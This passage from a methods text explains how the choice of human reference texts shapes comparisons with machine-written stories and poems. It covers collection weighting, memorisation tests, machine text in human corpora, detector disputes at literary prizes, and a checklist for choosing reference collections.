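Suppose 25% of the sentences in a set of machine stories are charged. The stories would be 16 percentage points too subdued compared with *The New Yorker*, almost exactly right compared with the workshop stories, and slightly too emotional compared with StoryStar. A researcher with only one of these collections could reach any of the three conclusions, depending on the collection, without making a mistake in the analysis.

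Pooling the collections doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how they are weighted. *The New Yorker* supplies 90% of the stories, so the human average is about 39% if each story counts equally and about 30% if each collection does. The machine stories fall short of the first average by 14 percentage points and of the second by 5.

Length has a similar effect within a single collection. When the base model continued *New Yorker* stories from the 40% point, its unevenness was 0.106, almost the same as the human authors' 0.107. From the 90% point, it was 0.075, against 0.100 for the human authors. Part of this gap probably reflects length, because the base model wrote few sentences and a standard deviation calculated from only a few jumps tends to be too low.

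### When the model has learned the reference texts

A comparison assumes that the machine texts are independent of the human ones. If a model has memorised the human texts, it may reproduce their wording or habits and seem more human than it would if compared with texts it had not memorised. Researchers test for memorisation by asking the model to recite the human texts.

D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, asked four models for 240 poems by 60 poets. They counted a poem as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's version into the original was at most 30% of the poem's length. Given the poet's name and the poem's first line, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reproduced 72 poems, Google's PaLM reproduced 10, and two smaller models, Pythia and GPT-2, reproduced none.

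The best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorized a poem was the poet's inclusion in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard teaching collection. The poems researchers are most likely to choose as typical of a genre are therefore also the ones a model is most likely to have memorized.

A poem may be in a model's training data even if the model fails to reproduce it. ChatGPT sometimes returned a poem, then a denial that it knew the poem, and then the poem again, all on the same day. When the prompt contained only the first line, it returned just 26 poems. PaLM continued the first line of Langston Hughes's "I, Too" with an invented poem, but produced the real one when the prompt asked for it by first line and author. When a study has a model continue a human text, a lack of copied lines is therefore weak evidence that the output is independent of the original.

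Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, tested GPT-4 on over 4,100 poems. They gave it each poem's title, author and first line and asked for the next five lines. They counted a poem as memorised if any five words in a row of GPT-4's output matched the real text. When they checked 300 poems by hand, this rule was 97% accurate. By this test, GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems.

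They also searched for the poems in Dolma, a public training dataset of three trillion tokens, and found 43% of them. Among the poems GPT-4 had memorised, the share was hardly higher, at 46%. An open dataset is therefore a poor guide to what a closed model was trained on. Poems are hard to keep out of training data because they are short and people copy them widely. The sites with the most of these poems included poetry websites, Reddit and the code-hosting site GitHub.

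Walsh and colleagues note that many of these poems are also in the human collection in their study of ChatGPT's poetic style. They don't know how this affected the poems the models wrote. GPT-4 had memorised many of these poems but still rhymed far more than the poets, so memorisation did not make its verse match the collection.

Newer models also reproduce some poets' work much better than others'. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models the first half of couplets by two classical Persian poets, Hafez and Saadi, and asked for the second half. GPT-5.2 supplied it, exactly or nearly, for 44.5% of Hafez's couplets but only 2.6% of Saadi's. Both poets wrote ghazals, so for a researcher comparing GPT-5.2's own ghazals with human ones, Saadi's would be a much more independent reference because the model can reproduce far fewer of his lines.

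Memorisation can also affect labelling. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) found in *Speak, Memory* that models performed much better on analysis tasks about books they had memorised. In StoryScope, a model labelled both famous published stories and new machine-written ones. It may have memorised some of the famous stories, but it could not have memorised the new ones.

### Machine writing in human collections

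Texts published after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, but they may be machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some machine text in 37% of their self-published novels, including 17.1% where the amount fell below their threshold for substantial use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained machine text, though such estimates depend on the detector. Contest entries may also contain machine text. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award counted 491 of 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly created with AI.

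Machine text in the human set makes people and models look more alike. If a share *c* of the supposedly human texts comes from a model like the one under study, then

measured difference in averages = (1 − *c*) × true difference

If *c* is 20%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. The StoryStar collection may include machine-written stories, because the researchers gathered it in February 2026. That could be one reason it is close to OLMo's endings, though the workshop stories are about as close.

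Researchers could use a detector to remove suspicious texts, but cases from 2026 show that it is hard to establish who wrote a text. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged almost all of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing, after classifying the 25 previous winning stories as human-written. The writer denied using AI. The prize's investigators examined drafts and time stamps for a month, established that the writer had spent 27 hours on the story, and let the award stand.

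The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had a similar dispute. According to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026), Pangram flagged stories by three of the writers who had won the prize since 2012. The prize's own review found the allegations against a 2026 winner unfounded.

Kejera argues that detectors are biased against writers of non-standard English. NPR notes that a well-known study finding such bias dates from 2023, before Pangram was available, and that most tests of Pangram have found no false positives for non-native writers. Still, any human story that a detector wrongly removes is likely to resemble machine writing, so filtering can exaggerate the difference researchers want to measure between human and machine texts. This effect would be tiny at Pangram's published false-positive rate of 0.04%, but that rate may not hold for every kind of fiction.

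### The cost of older texts

Using only human texts from before ChatGPT keeps out machine writing, but it also means that the human and machine texts come from different periods. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) uses Reddit posts from before 2018 to keep out machine text, and compares them with posts from early 2026 on Moltbook, a site where AI agents write to one another. The two sets are at least eight years apart, so they differ in events, slang and subjects as well as authorship.

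*SlopBench* uses even older material, including emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The paper acknowledges that these collections supply general norms but cannot show what a person would have written in response to the benchmark's 112 prompts.

Choosing older texts to avoid machine writing can increase the chance that a model has memorised them, because they have had more time to spread across the web and into training data. New stories written under supervision avoid both problems, but they cost more, and fiction written in a workshop or for a paid task may differ from fiction in a magazine or on a forum. Another option is old writing that never went online, such as workshop stories kept on paper.

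### Choosing the reference texts

A researcher can reduce these problems with a few steps:

1. Decide which writers the model is supposed to resemble, such as magazine authors or forum amateurs, and collect texts from the same period as the style requested.
2. Match the length of the texts and report how well the match worked. Chen and colleagues give the overlap between the length distributions of human and machine poems, which ranged from 48% to 92% in English, depending on the model.
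3. Match the task. If the model answers a premise, use people who answered one too, and note whether anyone edited their work.
4. Test whether the model can recite the human texts, and repeat the analysis without those it knows. For recent texts, record how they were written and report results with and without any that a detector flags.
5. Use at least two human collections and give the results for each before any pooled figure.
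6. Report how much the human texts differ from one another, on the same measure as the machine texts.

The baseline depends on which human texts the researcher compares. Milička and colleagues use two consecutive passages from the same text, which gives a strict baseline because the passages share an author and a subject. Comparing two collections of human texts gives a looser one. In *Narrative Flattening*, the stylistic distance between the final model's endings and the *New Yorker* originals was 0.52, while the distance between the two human collections furthest apart was 0.61. By that baseline, the machine endings differed from *New Yorker* fiction slightly less than some other human stories did.
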